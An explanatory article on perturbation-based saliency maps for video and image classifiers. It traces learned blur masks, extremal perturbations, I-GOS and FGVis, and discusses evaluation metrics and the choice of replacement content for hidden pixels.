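# Perturbation-based saliency maps for video classifiers: learning a mask that shows which frames and pixels drive a decision

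## Video classifiers, saliency maps and the idea of a mask

A video classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that labels what happens in a short video, such as *pour water*, *walking with dog* or *put-down plate*. A saliency map is an overlay that marks the pixels and moments the classifier's output depends on. Perturbation-based methods make this map by hiding part of the video, running the classifier again and checking whether the output changes. They can hide parts at random or, in a more directed way, use an optimisation procedure to adjust a mask, which is an array of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each pixel or frame stays visible. The procedure adjusts the mask until it isolates a small region that determines the output. Researchers first applied this technique to single photographs in 2017 and to video in 2020.

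People want saliency maps because test accuracy is a poor guide to what a classifier has learned. In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) imagine a kitchen robot that correctly recognises *put-down plate*. Its classifier might recognise the plate and infer the action, or recognise the downward movement and infer the object. Both classifiers can have the same accuracy, but the first goes wrong when a hand covers the plate and the second when somebody lowers a different object.

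### Clips and classifiers

A clip of T frames, each H by W pixels, is an array of T × H × W × 3 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. T is usually small. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cuts each video into 16 segments and takes one frame from each, at 112 by 112 pixels, which comes to 602,112 numbers. Vasu and colleagues use eight frames at 224 by 224 pixels. If the original video lasts ten seconds, eight evenly spaced frames are more than a second apart, and what happens between them can't affect the classifier's output or appear in a saliency map.

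The classifier maps this array to a list of scores, one per class. A final step called softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. We write f(X) for the probability that the classifier gives to one chosen class for the clip X. Training sets the network's weights, and an explanation method does not change them, so the network is called a frozen model.

Architectures differ mainly in how they handle time:

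- A 3D convolution slides a small filter along the time axis as well as across height and width; Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, used filters three frames long.
- In a recurrent design, an image network turns each frame into a list of features, and a second network reads these lists in order while carrying a memory forward.
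- A temporal shift network (TSM is the standard one) moves part of each frame's features to the neighbouring frames, so that an ordinary image convolution mixes information across time.
- Space-time attention cuts the frames into patches and computes, for each patch, how much to draw on patches elsewhere in the clip.

A video classifier can be built to relate frames to one another and still make little use of that ability. In *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021) introduced an attention network called TimeSformer and also trained a restricted version in which each image patch could attend only to patches in its own frame. On Kinetics-400, a large collection of human actions, the restricted version reached 76.9% accuracy, against 78.0% for the best full version. On Something-Something V2, where the classes describe what a hand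 does to an object regardless of what the object is, it reached only 36.6%, against 59.5%. A model can therefore score well on Kinetics-400 while making almost no use of motion.

### What a saliency map is about

A saliency map, or attribution map, gives each pixel of each frame a number for how much it contributes to the score of one class. The map describes the classifier rather than the scene, so if a network recognises cars by the road under them, a correct map for "car" highlights the road. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of sheep in which a standard image network also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

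Attribution maps look similar to maps of human gaze and maps of a network's attention weights. Some researchers use "saliency" to mean where people look. The attention weights in a network such as TimeSformer are part of its computation and are learned during training to improve its accuracy. An attribution map is computed separately, after training, and does not change the classifier's accuracy.

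### Three families of method

Gradient-based methods compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, which measures how much f(X) would change if a pixel changed slightly. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The raw maps are noisy, so many variants average gradients over several altered copies of the input. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, also illustrate a conceptual problem using a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, which is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. Its gradient is w for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one. Deep networks are not linear, so the problem is milder there, but Fong and Vedaldi argue that it helps explain why gradient maps respond strongly in places with no obvious information.

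Activation-based methods use the network's intermediate layers. The best known, Grad-CAM, takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and discards negative values. The resulting map is smooth and quick to compute, but it has only the resolution of that layer.

On video, computing Grad-CAM from the last convolutional layer loses much of the detail in time. R(2+1)D, the network that Tran and colleagues introduced, splits each 3D convolution into a spatial step followed by a temporal one. It halves the time axis three times, so 16 frames become 2, and reduces each frame from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7. Grad-CAM therefore has 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 values to interpolate across 200,704 pixel positions. In *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020)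 accordingly count only two distinct maps for the 16 input frames, and they left Grad-CAM out of their test of temporal localisation on this network. Such a map cannot single out one frame, such as the one in which a plate touches a table. The limit comes from the layer, not the Grad-CAM formula. On a recurrent classifier, where the image network processes each frame separately, Grad-CAM yields one map per frame.

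Perturbation-based methods change the input itself and record the output. Given a mask M and some replacement content B, such as a blurred copy of the clip, the altered clip is

X′ = M × X + (1 − M) × B,

pixel by pixel. Where M is 1 the original stays; where M is 0 the replacement takes over. The map has the resolution of the mask, and the mask can be as fine as the clip. The oldest version slides a grey square over the picture. RISE multiplies the image by thousands of random masks (4,000 for one network, 8,000 for another) and averages the masks, each weighted by the score it left standing.

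### Why optimise a mask

Ideally, one would test every possible mask and keep the best. This is just about feasible for masks that show or hide whole frames. A 16-frame clip has 2^16 = 65,536 such masks, which would take about eleven minutes to test at an assumed hundred clips a second. An 8-frame clip has only 256, so optimisation is hardly necessary for frames alone. It is necessary for pixels, because a mask that switches each pixel of a 16-frame clip on or off at 112 by 112 resolution has 2^200,704 possible settings, a number with 60,418 digits.

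The solution is to let the mask take values between 0 and 1 and improve it by gradient descent. Each step computes how the score would respond to a small change in each mask value, then adjusts all the values at once in the favourable direction. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps per image. Vasu and colleagues ran 500 per clip, which took 11.7 seconds with a TSM classifier. Gradient descent finds a good mask near its starting point but does not guarantee that it is the best one.

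The response to a mask value follows from the formula for X′. Raise M slightly at one pixel, and that pixel moves from B towards X. To first order the score changes in proportion to

(gradient of the score with respect to that pixel) × (X − B),

added up over the three colours. On a blank wall the blurred copy hardly differs from the original, X − B is close to zero, and the classifier has almost no influence on the mask there; whatever penalty the method puts on mask size decides instead.

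The same expression shows that the method needs gradients with respect to the input, and computing them requires the network's weights. Papers differ in whether they call such a method a black-box one. Fong and Vedaldi offer their framework for "any black box algorithm" but explain that it works by computing the black box's gradient. Li and colleagues, in 2021, describe most perturbation methods as using only a network's input and output, but train their own masks by gradient descent. Vasu and colleagues write that perturbation methods treat the classifier as a black box, but optimise with Adam, a gradient-based algorithm. Petsiuk and colleagues use the term more strictly. They list Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks among the methods that need access to a model's internals, and reserve "black-box" for methods like RISE that only submit inputs and read the output scores.

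Petsiuk and colleagues' usage is better because the difference matters in practice. An outside auditor who can only send clips to a company's server can run RISE but cannot optimise a mask by gradient descent. Mask optimisation can fairly be called "model-agnostic" in a weaker sense, because the procedure is the same for any differentiable architecture and does not require choosing a layer or changing the rules of backpropagation. But the architecture can still cause problems. Gradients in a recurrent network tend to fade before they reach the early frames, so Li and colleagues modified their recurrent classifier to block the gradient through its memory and average its predictions over all time steps.

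### Preserving and deleting

An optimiser needs a goal, and Fong and Vedaldi set out two. In the "preservation game" the mask should keep as little as possible while the class score stays high. In the "deletion game" it should hide as little as possible while the score collapses. With m for the mask values and X′ for the clip that results, the basic objectives are:

- preservation: minimise λ × (sum of m) − f(X′)
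- deletion: minimise λ × (sum of 1 − m) + f(X′)

λ sets the weight of the area penalty. Both formulas need a further constraint, because on their own they can favour an adversarial mask, which changes the score through fine patterns to which the network is unusually sensitive. Single-image work from 2017 onwards added smoothness terms for this reason.

The preservation and deletion games can select different frames. Suppose an eight-frame clip shows somebody setting a plate on a table, with the plate in the air in frame 3 and the hand letting go in frame 6. If either frame alone is enough for the classifier to answer *put-down plate*, the smallest preservation mask keeps one frame. The smallest deletion mask has to hide both, because the classifier still gives that answer if either one is visible. If the classifier instead needs both frames, because neither alone shows that the plate went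 down, the smallest preservation mask keeps both and the smallest deletion mask hides only one.

Preservation is thus a search for sufficient evidence, and deletion is a search for necessary evidence. When either frame is enough, two preservation masks are equally good, and a single run returns at most one of them. The classifier can therefore still answer correctly without frame 3, even if the mask selects only that frame.

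### Scoring a map

Nobody knows the true contribution of each pixel, so researchers score maps indirectly. The pointing game compares a map with human annotation. A map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the box that a person drew around the relevant object or actor, and a miss otherwise. The final score is the proportion of hits. Li and colleagues allow a tolerance of 7 pixels around the peak, and they add a temporal version in which the frame with the highest value must fall inside the labelled segment. A randomly chosen frame would hit at a rate equal to the segment's share of the clip, so a percentage means little without that share. Petsiuk and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that the game rewards agreement with people, so a map that correctly shows a classifier's reliance on the road counts as a miss if the box surrounds the car.

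Their alternative scores a map by how the classifier's output changes as pixels are restored or removed. The *insertion* test starts from a heavily blurred image, restores the original pixels from most to least important according to the map, and records the class score after each step. A good map makes the score rise early, so the area under the curve (AUC) is large. The *deletion* test starts from the intact image and removes the most important pixels first. A good map makes the score fall early, so a smaller area is better. Both tests also work on clips, using either pixels or whole frames.

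Suppose the scores during an insertion run are these:

| Share of the clip restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives four strips, each 0.25 wide, with a total area of 0.25 × (0.05/2 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.90/2) = 0.68. A map that ranked the useless parts first might leave the score near 0.05 until the last step, for an area of about 0.16. Li and colleagues instead average the scores after each step, which here gives (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.90)/4 = 0.79. The two results converge as the steps get finer, but the difference is one reason not to compare AUC values across papers.

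Petsiuk and colleagues use different replacement content for insertion and deletion. For insertion they blur the image, because a sharp-edged patch on a plain background can mislead the classifier. An oval patch, for example, may pass for a balloon. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred spot from its surroundings. On ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet50 classifier, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both metrics, scoring 0.727 against 0.677 for insertion and 0.108 against 0.123 for deletion, where lower is better. On video the two metrics often rank methods differently, and by 2021 researchers were testing the metrics as well as the maps.

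## 2017 to 2019: learning a blur mask for a single image

The loss functions that researchers now use on clips come from work on single photographs, and so do several of their weaknesses. Fong and Vedaldi began in 2017 with a mask that blurs part of a picture until an image classifier stops recognising the object. With x for the photograph, b for a blurred copy and m for the mask, the altered image is

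x̂ = m·x + (1 − m)·b,

which is the formula for X′ above, applied to one frame.

Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, describe the 2017 method with this formula, and Li and colleagues use it in their 2020 paper on video clips. In Fong and Vedaldi's own, slightly different version, the mask value sets the width of the blur at each pixel, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The two versions agree wherever the mask shows or hides a pixel completely. At a mask value of 0.5, the formula above blends a sharp image with a blurred one, while Fong and Vedaldi's version blurs the image moderately. They also allow a constant colour or random noise in place of the blur, and later research examined the choice between such replacements.

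### The loss function

Fong and Vedaldi add a smoothness term to the deletion objective given earlier, so the loss becomes:

λ₁ × Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ × Σ|∇m|^β + f(x̂), with f(x̂) averaged over small random shifts.

The area term Σ(1 − m) is an L1 penalty. It pushes every mask value toward 1 with the same strength, whether the value is 0.2 or 0.95, so the values for pixels that don't need to be hidden return all the way to 1. A penalty on the squares of (1 − m) would weaken as a value approached 1 and leave some of these pixels slightly hidden.

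The term Σ|∇m|^β is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. For example, the rows 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 each hide two values (0 means hidden), so the L1 penalty is the same for both. But the first row, where the hidden values are adjacent, has two jumps and the second has four, so the total variation is lower for the first. Fong and Vedaldi also raise each difference to the power β = 3, which makes the penalty smaller for gradual edges than for sharp ones. A drop from 1 to 0 in one step adds 1 to the penalty, while the same drop in two steps of 0.5 adds 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. Their masks therefore have soft borders.

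### One optimisation step

The mask has only 28 × 28 = 784 adjustable values for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. It starts as a disc in the centre of the picture, just large enough that blurring it lowers the score 99% as far as blurring the whole picture would. Each of the 300 steps then runs as follows:

1. Enlarge the mask eightfold to 224 by 224 and smooth it with a Gaussian blur 5 pixels wide.
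2. Shift the mask and the photograph against each other by a random whole number of pixels, from 0 to 3.
3. Mix the photograph with its blurred copy according to the mask.
4. Run the classifier on the mixture and add the two penalties to the class score.
5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the 784 mask values.
6. Change the mask values with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.1, and keep them between 0 and 1.

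The gradient in step 5 explains much of how these masks behave. Assume for the moment that every pixel has its own mask value. The mask affects the score only through the altered image, so by the chain rule

∂f/∂m = (∂f/∂x̂) × (∂x̂/∂m).

Differentiating x̂ = m·x + (1 − m)·b with respect to m leaves x − b, which gives the expression stated earlier,

∂f/∂m = (∂f/∂x̂) × (x − b),

added up over the three colours. The factor ∂f/∂x̂ is an ordinary gradient saliency map, computed on the altered picture. Each step thus takes a fresh gradient map and weights it by what the blur removed at that pixel.

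A made-up example shows how the score and the L1 penalty compete when λ₁ is 0.0001, the value Fong and Vedaldi used. A grey pixel on the edge of an object has the value 0.9 and the blurred value 0.5, and the score rises by 0.002 per unit of the pixel's brightness. The score then contributes 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008 to the gradient, and the L1 penalty contributes −0.0001. The total is positive, so a descent step lowers the mask value and hides more of the pixel. A second pixel, in a smooth area, has the value 0.50 and the blurred value 0.49, and the classifier is equally sensitive to it. The score contributes only 0.00002, so the penalty outweighs it and the mask value moves back towards 1.

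Blurring a completely flat area doesn't change it, so only the penalties determine the mask there. The deletion game keeps the pixels and the preservation game hides them, so both mark the area as unimportant. For example, if a classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by the clear blue sky around them, blurring the sky doesn't change the score, and neither mask shows that the classifier uses it. The variable-width blur has the same problem, because a flat area looks the same at every width. The smoothness term can pull a flat area into the mask if its neighbours are in it, but this gives no information about the classifier.

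### Adversarial masks

Minimising the deletion loss is much like making an adversarial example, a picture with small changes chosen to make a network misclassify it. Both follow the gradient towards a wrong answer, so an unconstrained optimiser can easily produce an adversarial mask.

Fong and Vedaldi show two such failures. In one, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In the other, which replaced pixels with a constant colour, the mask should have hidden a pole but added sharp-edged shapes to the sky. In both cases the network stopped recognising the picture correctly. Constant colours and noise cause such failures more easily than blur, because they can create strong contrasts that were not in the photograph.

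The low-resolution mask limits the patterns the optimiser can produce. Each mask value controls a block of about 8 by 8 pixels, so its gradient is a weighted sum of (∂f/∂x̂) × (x − b) over the block. If hiding one pixel would lower the score by 0.003 and hiding its neighbour would raise it by 0.003, a pixel-level mask can hide only the first. A coarse mask hides both about equally, so the two effects cancel. The random shifts discourage patterns that depend on exact alignment, because the mask has to lower the score on average over several positions. The total variation term penalises the checkerboards and speckles that remain.

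Qi and colleagues measured the effect of total variation in I-GOS, their version of the method, using the image classifier VGG19. With one mask value per pixel, removing total variation slightly improved the deletion score, from 0.0336 to 0.0308 (lower is better), but reduced the insertion score from 0.5246 to 0.3712 (higher is better). This pattern is expected from adversarial masks, which can destroy a prediction by damaging a few irrelevant pixels, but those pixels do not let the network recognise the object when everything else is blurred. With a 28 × 28 mask, removing total variation reduced the insertion score only from 0.5701 to 0.5181, so the coarse grid alone gives considerable protection against adversarial masks.

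That protection makes the mask less detailed. A grid cell 8 pixels wide is too coarse to trace a spider's leg or a fence wire, and a method that prevents speckles also misses evidence that is scattered in small spots.

### What the first masks showed

Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a prediction about the classifier that anyone can test by editing the picture. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. When they blurred each by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the score more. The training pictures for this class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. For a picture of a truck, contrastive excitation backprop, a rival method that sends a class-specific signal backwards through the network, highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on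 the learned mask suppressed it.

To check on a larger scale that the masks were not adversarial, they smoothed the masks further, cut them into on-off shapes and applied these to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The scores fell quickly whether they filled the shapes with blur, noise or a constant colour, although they had optimised the masks using only blur. A fine pattern tuned to one kind of replacement would probably have stopped working after these changes. The experiment is good evidence that the average mask is not adversarial, but it does not prove this for any single mask.

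In another test they drew the tightest box around each method's highlighted area, blurred the box and looked for the smallest box that lowered the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because only their method is optimised to find small areas whose blurring lowers the score.

They also compared the mask values around the eyes and feet of animals in 3,558 photographs from 76 classes. In every class, the masks hid the eyes more than the feet, but the size of the difference varied. The average ratio of the mask value at the feet to the value at the eyes was 3.82 for tigers but only 1.07 for bison.

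Adversarial examples threaten the method, but the masks can also help detect them and recover the original label. Masks for adversarially altered photographs looked abnormal, and a second network trained on the masks separated altered from clean photographs with 93.6% accuracy. When Fong and Vedaldi applied the mask for the false label to the altered photograph, the network again ranked its original label first in 40.64% of 5,000 cases. The attack was a simple one-step method, so these results are weak evidence of how well the masks would work against an attacker who knows about them.

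The masks did less well in the pointing game. On about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each, they hit the right object 37.49% of the time. Always pointing at the centre scored 27.93%, Grad-CAM 41.10% and contrastive excitation backprop 50.95%. Moving a blurred disc across the picture, with no mask optimisation, scored 45.41%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well, because a deletion mask is optimised to cover the smallest decisive part of the image, which can lie outside the object. They also noticed that their masks failed on very small objects, which they blamed on the L1 and total-variation penalties. The disc's better result suggests that blurring was a sound way to hide parts of the image and that the optimisation was the weak point.

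### The trouble with penalty weights

Two years later Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, traced much of this weakness to the loss function, which adds up a class score, an area and a measure of roughness that have no common unit. With the 2017 weights as printed, hiding all 784 cells adds 784 × 0.0001 = 0.078 to the loss, while the class score can fall by almost 1. With λ₂ = 0.01, a single hard edge between two cells adds 0.01, as much as hiding 100 cells. Neither the photograph nor the classifier determines these weights, so there is no principled way to say which of the resulting masks is right. Fong and Vedaldi used a λ₁ ten times as large and a different β for their pointing game.

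The masks also depended on other settings. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, ran the 2017 method on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and changed one setting at a time. They changed the blur radius from 10 to 5 or 30, and the number of steps from 300 to 10, 150 or 450. The maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 changed strongly, and they also varied with the random seed. The average accuracy scores that papers usually report did not reveal this instability. Maps for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial noise were much more stable. Some of the instability therefore seems to arise because ordinary networks are sensitive to fine patterns, and better penalty weights alone would not fix it.

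### Extremal perturbations

Fong and colleagues replace the area penalty with a fixed area. The user chooses what fraction a of the picture the mask should cover, say 10%, and the optimiser searches for the mask of exactly that size that gives the highest class score. They call this mask an extremal perturbation. Masks for 10% and 20% are clearly related to each other, unlike masks for two different values of λ₁.

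Gradient descent cannot directly obey a rule such as "exactly 10% of the values are 1 and the rest are 0". Fong and colleagues therefore sort the mask values in ascending order and compare them with a template of zeros followed by ones, in which the share of ones is a. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. For a mask of four values, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and an area of 0.5, the calculation is:

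| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted mask values | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Template | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. It pushes the two larger values up and the two smaller ones down, and it pushes hardest on 0.6, which is furthest from its target. A mask with 0.5 everywhere has the right total area, but its penalty is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The sorted penalty enforces the mask's size and also pushes each pixel's value toward 0 or 1, while an L1 penalty depends only on the total.

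The template does not determine which pixels should stay visible. If the classifier's gradient raises a mask value of 0.2 above another value of 0.6, the two swap places in the sorted list, and the penalty starts to push the first value up. Backpropagation still works through the sorting step because the program records where each value came from and sends its gradient back there, as Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) explain in their *Supplementary Materials*. The penalty needs only a list of numbers, so it also works beyond the pixels of a single image. Fong and colleagues used it to select among the 528 feature channels of an intermediate network layer, and Li and colleagues applied it in 2020 to all the pixels of a clip together.

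The new loss still has a weight, λ, on the sorted penalty. Fong and colleagues argue that it matters much less than the old weights, because they want the optimiser to meet the area target almost exactly and can therefore make λ very large. They start it at 300 and double it twice during 1,600 steps. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the implementation that accompanies the paper, averages the squared differences instead of adding them, so the example above gives 0.055 instead of 0.22. It also raises the weight by 0.35% at every step, from 300 to about 4,900 after the default 800 steps. Anyone who copies λ = 300 from the code into the printed formula gets a far stronger penalty, because the formula adds the squared differences over tens of thousands of pixels.

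### Smooth masks without a smoothness penalty

Fong and colleagues also removed the total-variation term, which penalised rough masks, and instead built the mask so that it is always smooth. The optimiser adjusts a coarse grid, and a smooth, bump-shaped kernel spreads each grid point's value over the surrounding pixels. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the code uses a 32 by 32 grid by default.

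Fong and colleagues combine overlapping bumps by giving each pixel the largest contribution it receives from any grid point. Take the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and a kernel that gives each neighbour half as much weight as the centre. The row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. Averaging would instead give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, which spreads over the same pixels but lowers the peak to 0.5. The pixel that the optimiser selected would then be half hidden, and the mask could hardly match a template of zeros and ones. Fong and colleagues also prove that a mask built with their method never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel does.

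Taking the largest contribution creates a problem for the optimiser, because only the winning grid point receives a gradient. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smooth maximum, a weighted average in which a contribution z has the weight exp(z/T):

smax(z₁, z₂, …) = Σ zᵢ exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zᵢ/T).

The formula gives nearly the plain average when T is large, because all weights are nearly equal, and nearly the maximum when T is close to 0, because the largest contribution gets almost all the weight. They set 1/T to about 20, which keeps the result close to the maximum while still giving some gradient to contributions just below the largest.

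The replacement content also changed. The code stores eight versions of the picture, from sharp to a blur 20 pixels wide, and uses each mask value to interpolate between the two nearest versions. A value of 0.5 gives a medium blur, as in the 2017 formula. Instead of applying small random shifts, the code mirrors the altered picture left to right at every second step.

### The smallest sufficient area

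A mask of fixed area does not show how much of the picture the classifier needs, so Fong and colleagues compute separate masks for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the picture. They choose the smallest area at which the class score before softmax is at least as high as on the intact photograph. For a photograph of a porcupine, one small region was both sufficient and necessary for a high score. Keeping only about 15% of the picture visible gave a higher score than the full picture, and hiding about 20% lowered the score to roughly that of a completely blurred picture.

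If the mask for 10% fails to keep the score and the mask for 20% succeeds, then in principle no mask of 10% could have kept it, so one extremal mask gives information about a whole family of smaller ones. In practice, this holds only if the optimiser found the best mask of each size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The conclusion also covers only smooth masks and the six areas, so an optimal area of "20%" means that an area between 10% and 20% may be enough.

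Fong and colleagues also tested whether, among masks smaller than the optimal area, a larger mask always scores at least as high as a smaller one. This held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation photographs. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a photograph whose optimal area is 5% or 10% passes automatically: the six areas listed above include no two smaller ones to compare.

The *Supplementary Materials* compare the 2017 masks with the new ones on the first 60 ImageNet validation photographs. The 2017 masks always form one connected patch, so they can't mark two separate animals, and some of them miss the object entirely or look speckled. Fong and colleagues suspect that the trade-off between the L1 and total-variation terms partly causes these problems. The old masks explain a GoogLeNet classifier and the new ones a VGG16, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the change in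 method.

They also randomized VGG16's trained weights layer by layer, starting from the output, to check that the masks depend on what the network has learned. The masks looked random once the later convolutional layers were randomized. When only the final, fully connected layers were random, the masks still tended to follow the object because the intact earlier layers still detected its features.

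For the pointing game, Fong and colleagues had to convert their masks, because an on-off mask has no single highest point. They added up the masks for four small areas and blurred the sum. They tested on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object, and on COCO. The percentages of hits were:

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
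| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations came first in one column out of four and were within three percentage points of the best method in the others. This is a clear advance on the 2017 masks, which Fong and colleagues describe as not competitive on this benchmark. It does not show that the new masks are better than Grad-CAM, which needs only one forward and one backward pass, while the mask needs 1,600 steps for each area. The better argument for the new masks is that their meaning is explicit. A user who sees a 10% mask knows what the optimiser was set up to find and can check the score it achieved.

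### Two changes to the gradient

Qi and colleagues kept the 2017 loss but changed the direction in which the optimiser moves, because they found that ordinary gradient descent was slow and could get stuck. In the 2017 method, the mask for a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, had ended up on a person, and the mask for a photograph of an impala had ended up on the grass. Their method, I-GOS, uses the fact that blurring the whole picture produces a very low score. At each step it scales the current mask towards 0 in 20 stages, computes the gradient at every stage and averages the results. This average, known as an integrated gradient, reflects changes along the whole path to the fully blurred picture, while the ordinary gradient reflects only tiny changes to the current mask. A line search then tries a large step and shortens it until the loss falls enough. I-GOS also adds different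 random noise to the picture at each stage to discourage adversarial masks.

I-GOS needed 13 steps on average. On a ResNet50 with full-resolution masks, it took 6.07 seconds per photograph, against 17.03 seconds for the 2017 method with up to 500 steps. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG19, it improved the deletion score from 0.0482 to 0.0336 and the insertion score from 0.4158 to 0.5246. The insertion result is stronger evidence, because both methods optimise what the deletion test measures, with the same blurred picture as the replacement. With identical penalty weights and a 28 × 28 mask, I-GOS also reached a lower total loss than the 2017 method at all three settings that Qi and colleagues tried (for example, 0.2241 against 0.3349), which is direct evidence that it optimises better. It did not solve the problem of choosing those weights, and Qi and colleagues could not prove that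 the procedure converges. They found that it usually works poorly when the classifier is wrong or gives the class a probability below 0.01.

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, dealt with adversarial masks in a way that does not require coarse or smooth ones. They wanted to show fine detail, such as tiny lesions in photographs of the retina. Their method, FGVis, has a separate mask value for every colour of every pixel and replaces hidden content with grey. Its central rule concerns the neurons inside the network. A neuron may respond to the altered picture only if it also responded to the original, and no more strongly. If h(x) is the activation on the original and h(x̂) the activation on the altered picture, then for a positive h(x) the rule is

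0 ≤ h(x̂) ≤ h(x).

FGVis leaves the forward pass unchanged and enforces the rule in the backward pass, by setting the gradient through a neuron to zero when its activation is outside its limits. The gradients then do not push the optimiser to create features that were absent from the photograph.

To test the rule, Wagner and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and optimised a mask for each to show evidence for the class that the network ranked least likely, such as a limousine in a picture of a lizard. The optimiser started from a grey picture, with no penalty on the size of the mask. Without the rule, all four networks tested assigned the resulting picture to the absent class in 100% of cases. With the rule, this happened in 0.2% of cases for VGG16 and in none for AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. An unconstrained mask may therefore have little to do with the content of a photograph,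 since dimming pixels was enough to make the networks classify it as something absent from it.

The fine masks revealed the network's dependence on colour, which a mask with one value per pixel can't show. Masks for school buses preserved the yellow, while those for minivans preserved mostly edges. Wagner and colleagues then swapped the colour channels of the photographs. The network still recognised 83.3% of the minivans but only 8.3% of the school buses, although these figures are based on only 21 minivans and 42 buses.

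FGVis also achieved a deletion score of 0.0644 on ResNet50, compared with 0.1076 for RISE. This result deserves more caution than the limousine test because the rule prevents a mask from switching features on but not from switching them off. A few well-placed grey pixels may therefore break up an object's outline, and so improve the deletion score, without covering the object. The method also needs the activations after every nonlinear layer for both the original and the altered picture, so it loses some of the independence from architecture that made mask optimisation attractive.

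## 2017 to 2020: choosing what replaces the hidden pixels

A mask measures each pixel's importance relative to the content that replaces it, so a different replacement can give a different map. In a linear classifier, replacing a pixel of value x and weight w with a value r lowers the score by w × (x − r). Suppose pixel A has value 0.9 and weight 1, and pixel B has value 0.1 and weight 2. With black (0) as the replacement, hiding A lowers the score by 0.9 and hiding B lowers it by 0.2, so A matters more. With mid-grey (0.5), hiding A lowers the score by 0.4, but hiding B raises it by 0.8, so B now counts as evidence against the class. Both results are correct for the replacement used.

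*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) also uses linear models to show that no replacement is neutral. If zeros replace the hidden pixels, the best ranking of the pixels depends on each pixel's weight times its value (w × x), but if random noise is added to them, it depends only on the weight (w).

The usual replacements compare as follows:

| Replacement | Removes | Leaves | Distance from the training data |
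|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour, such as black or the average colour of the training set | Detail, shading and colour | Content that already has this colour, and the outline of the mask | Large |
| Random noise | Detail, shading and colour | The outline of the mask, plus a grain of its own | Large |
| Blur | Fine detail and texture | Colour, shading and large shapes | Moderate |
| Mean frame, the average of all frames in the clip | Movement and the order of events | The still background and faint trails of moving objects | Moderate to large, depending on how much moves |
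| Generated infill | Whatever the generator can't guess from the visible part | Whatever it can guess | Small, if the generator is good |

### Constant colours and noise

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) studied this choice for integrated gradients, which multiplies the path averages used in I-GOS by x − r. If the replacement image is black, black pixels get no importance, even when they belong to a killer whale. Learned masks also miss black pixels when the replacement is black, and they miss flat areas when it is a blur. A value of zero isn't necessarily neutral. In the paper's example of a medical model that uses blood sugar, a reading of 0 would mean a fatal condition, not a missing measurement.

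Replacing pixels with random noise avoids consistently missing pixels of one particular colour, but a single draw can match the original at some pixels by chance. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore averaged over many draws. They also compared replacements on 1,000 photographs by removing the pixels that each map ranked highest. Maps based on uniform noise or on real training images mostly did best. Maps based on blur did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test partly favours maps that use the same replacement as it does. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best replacement.

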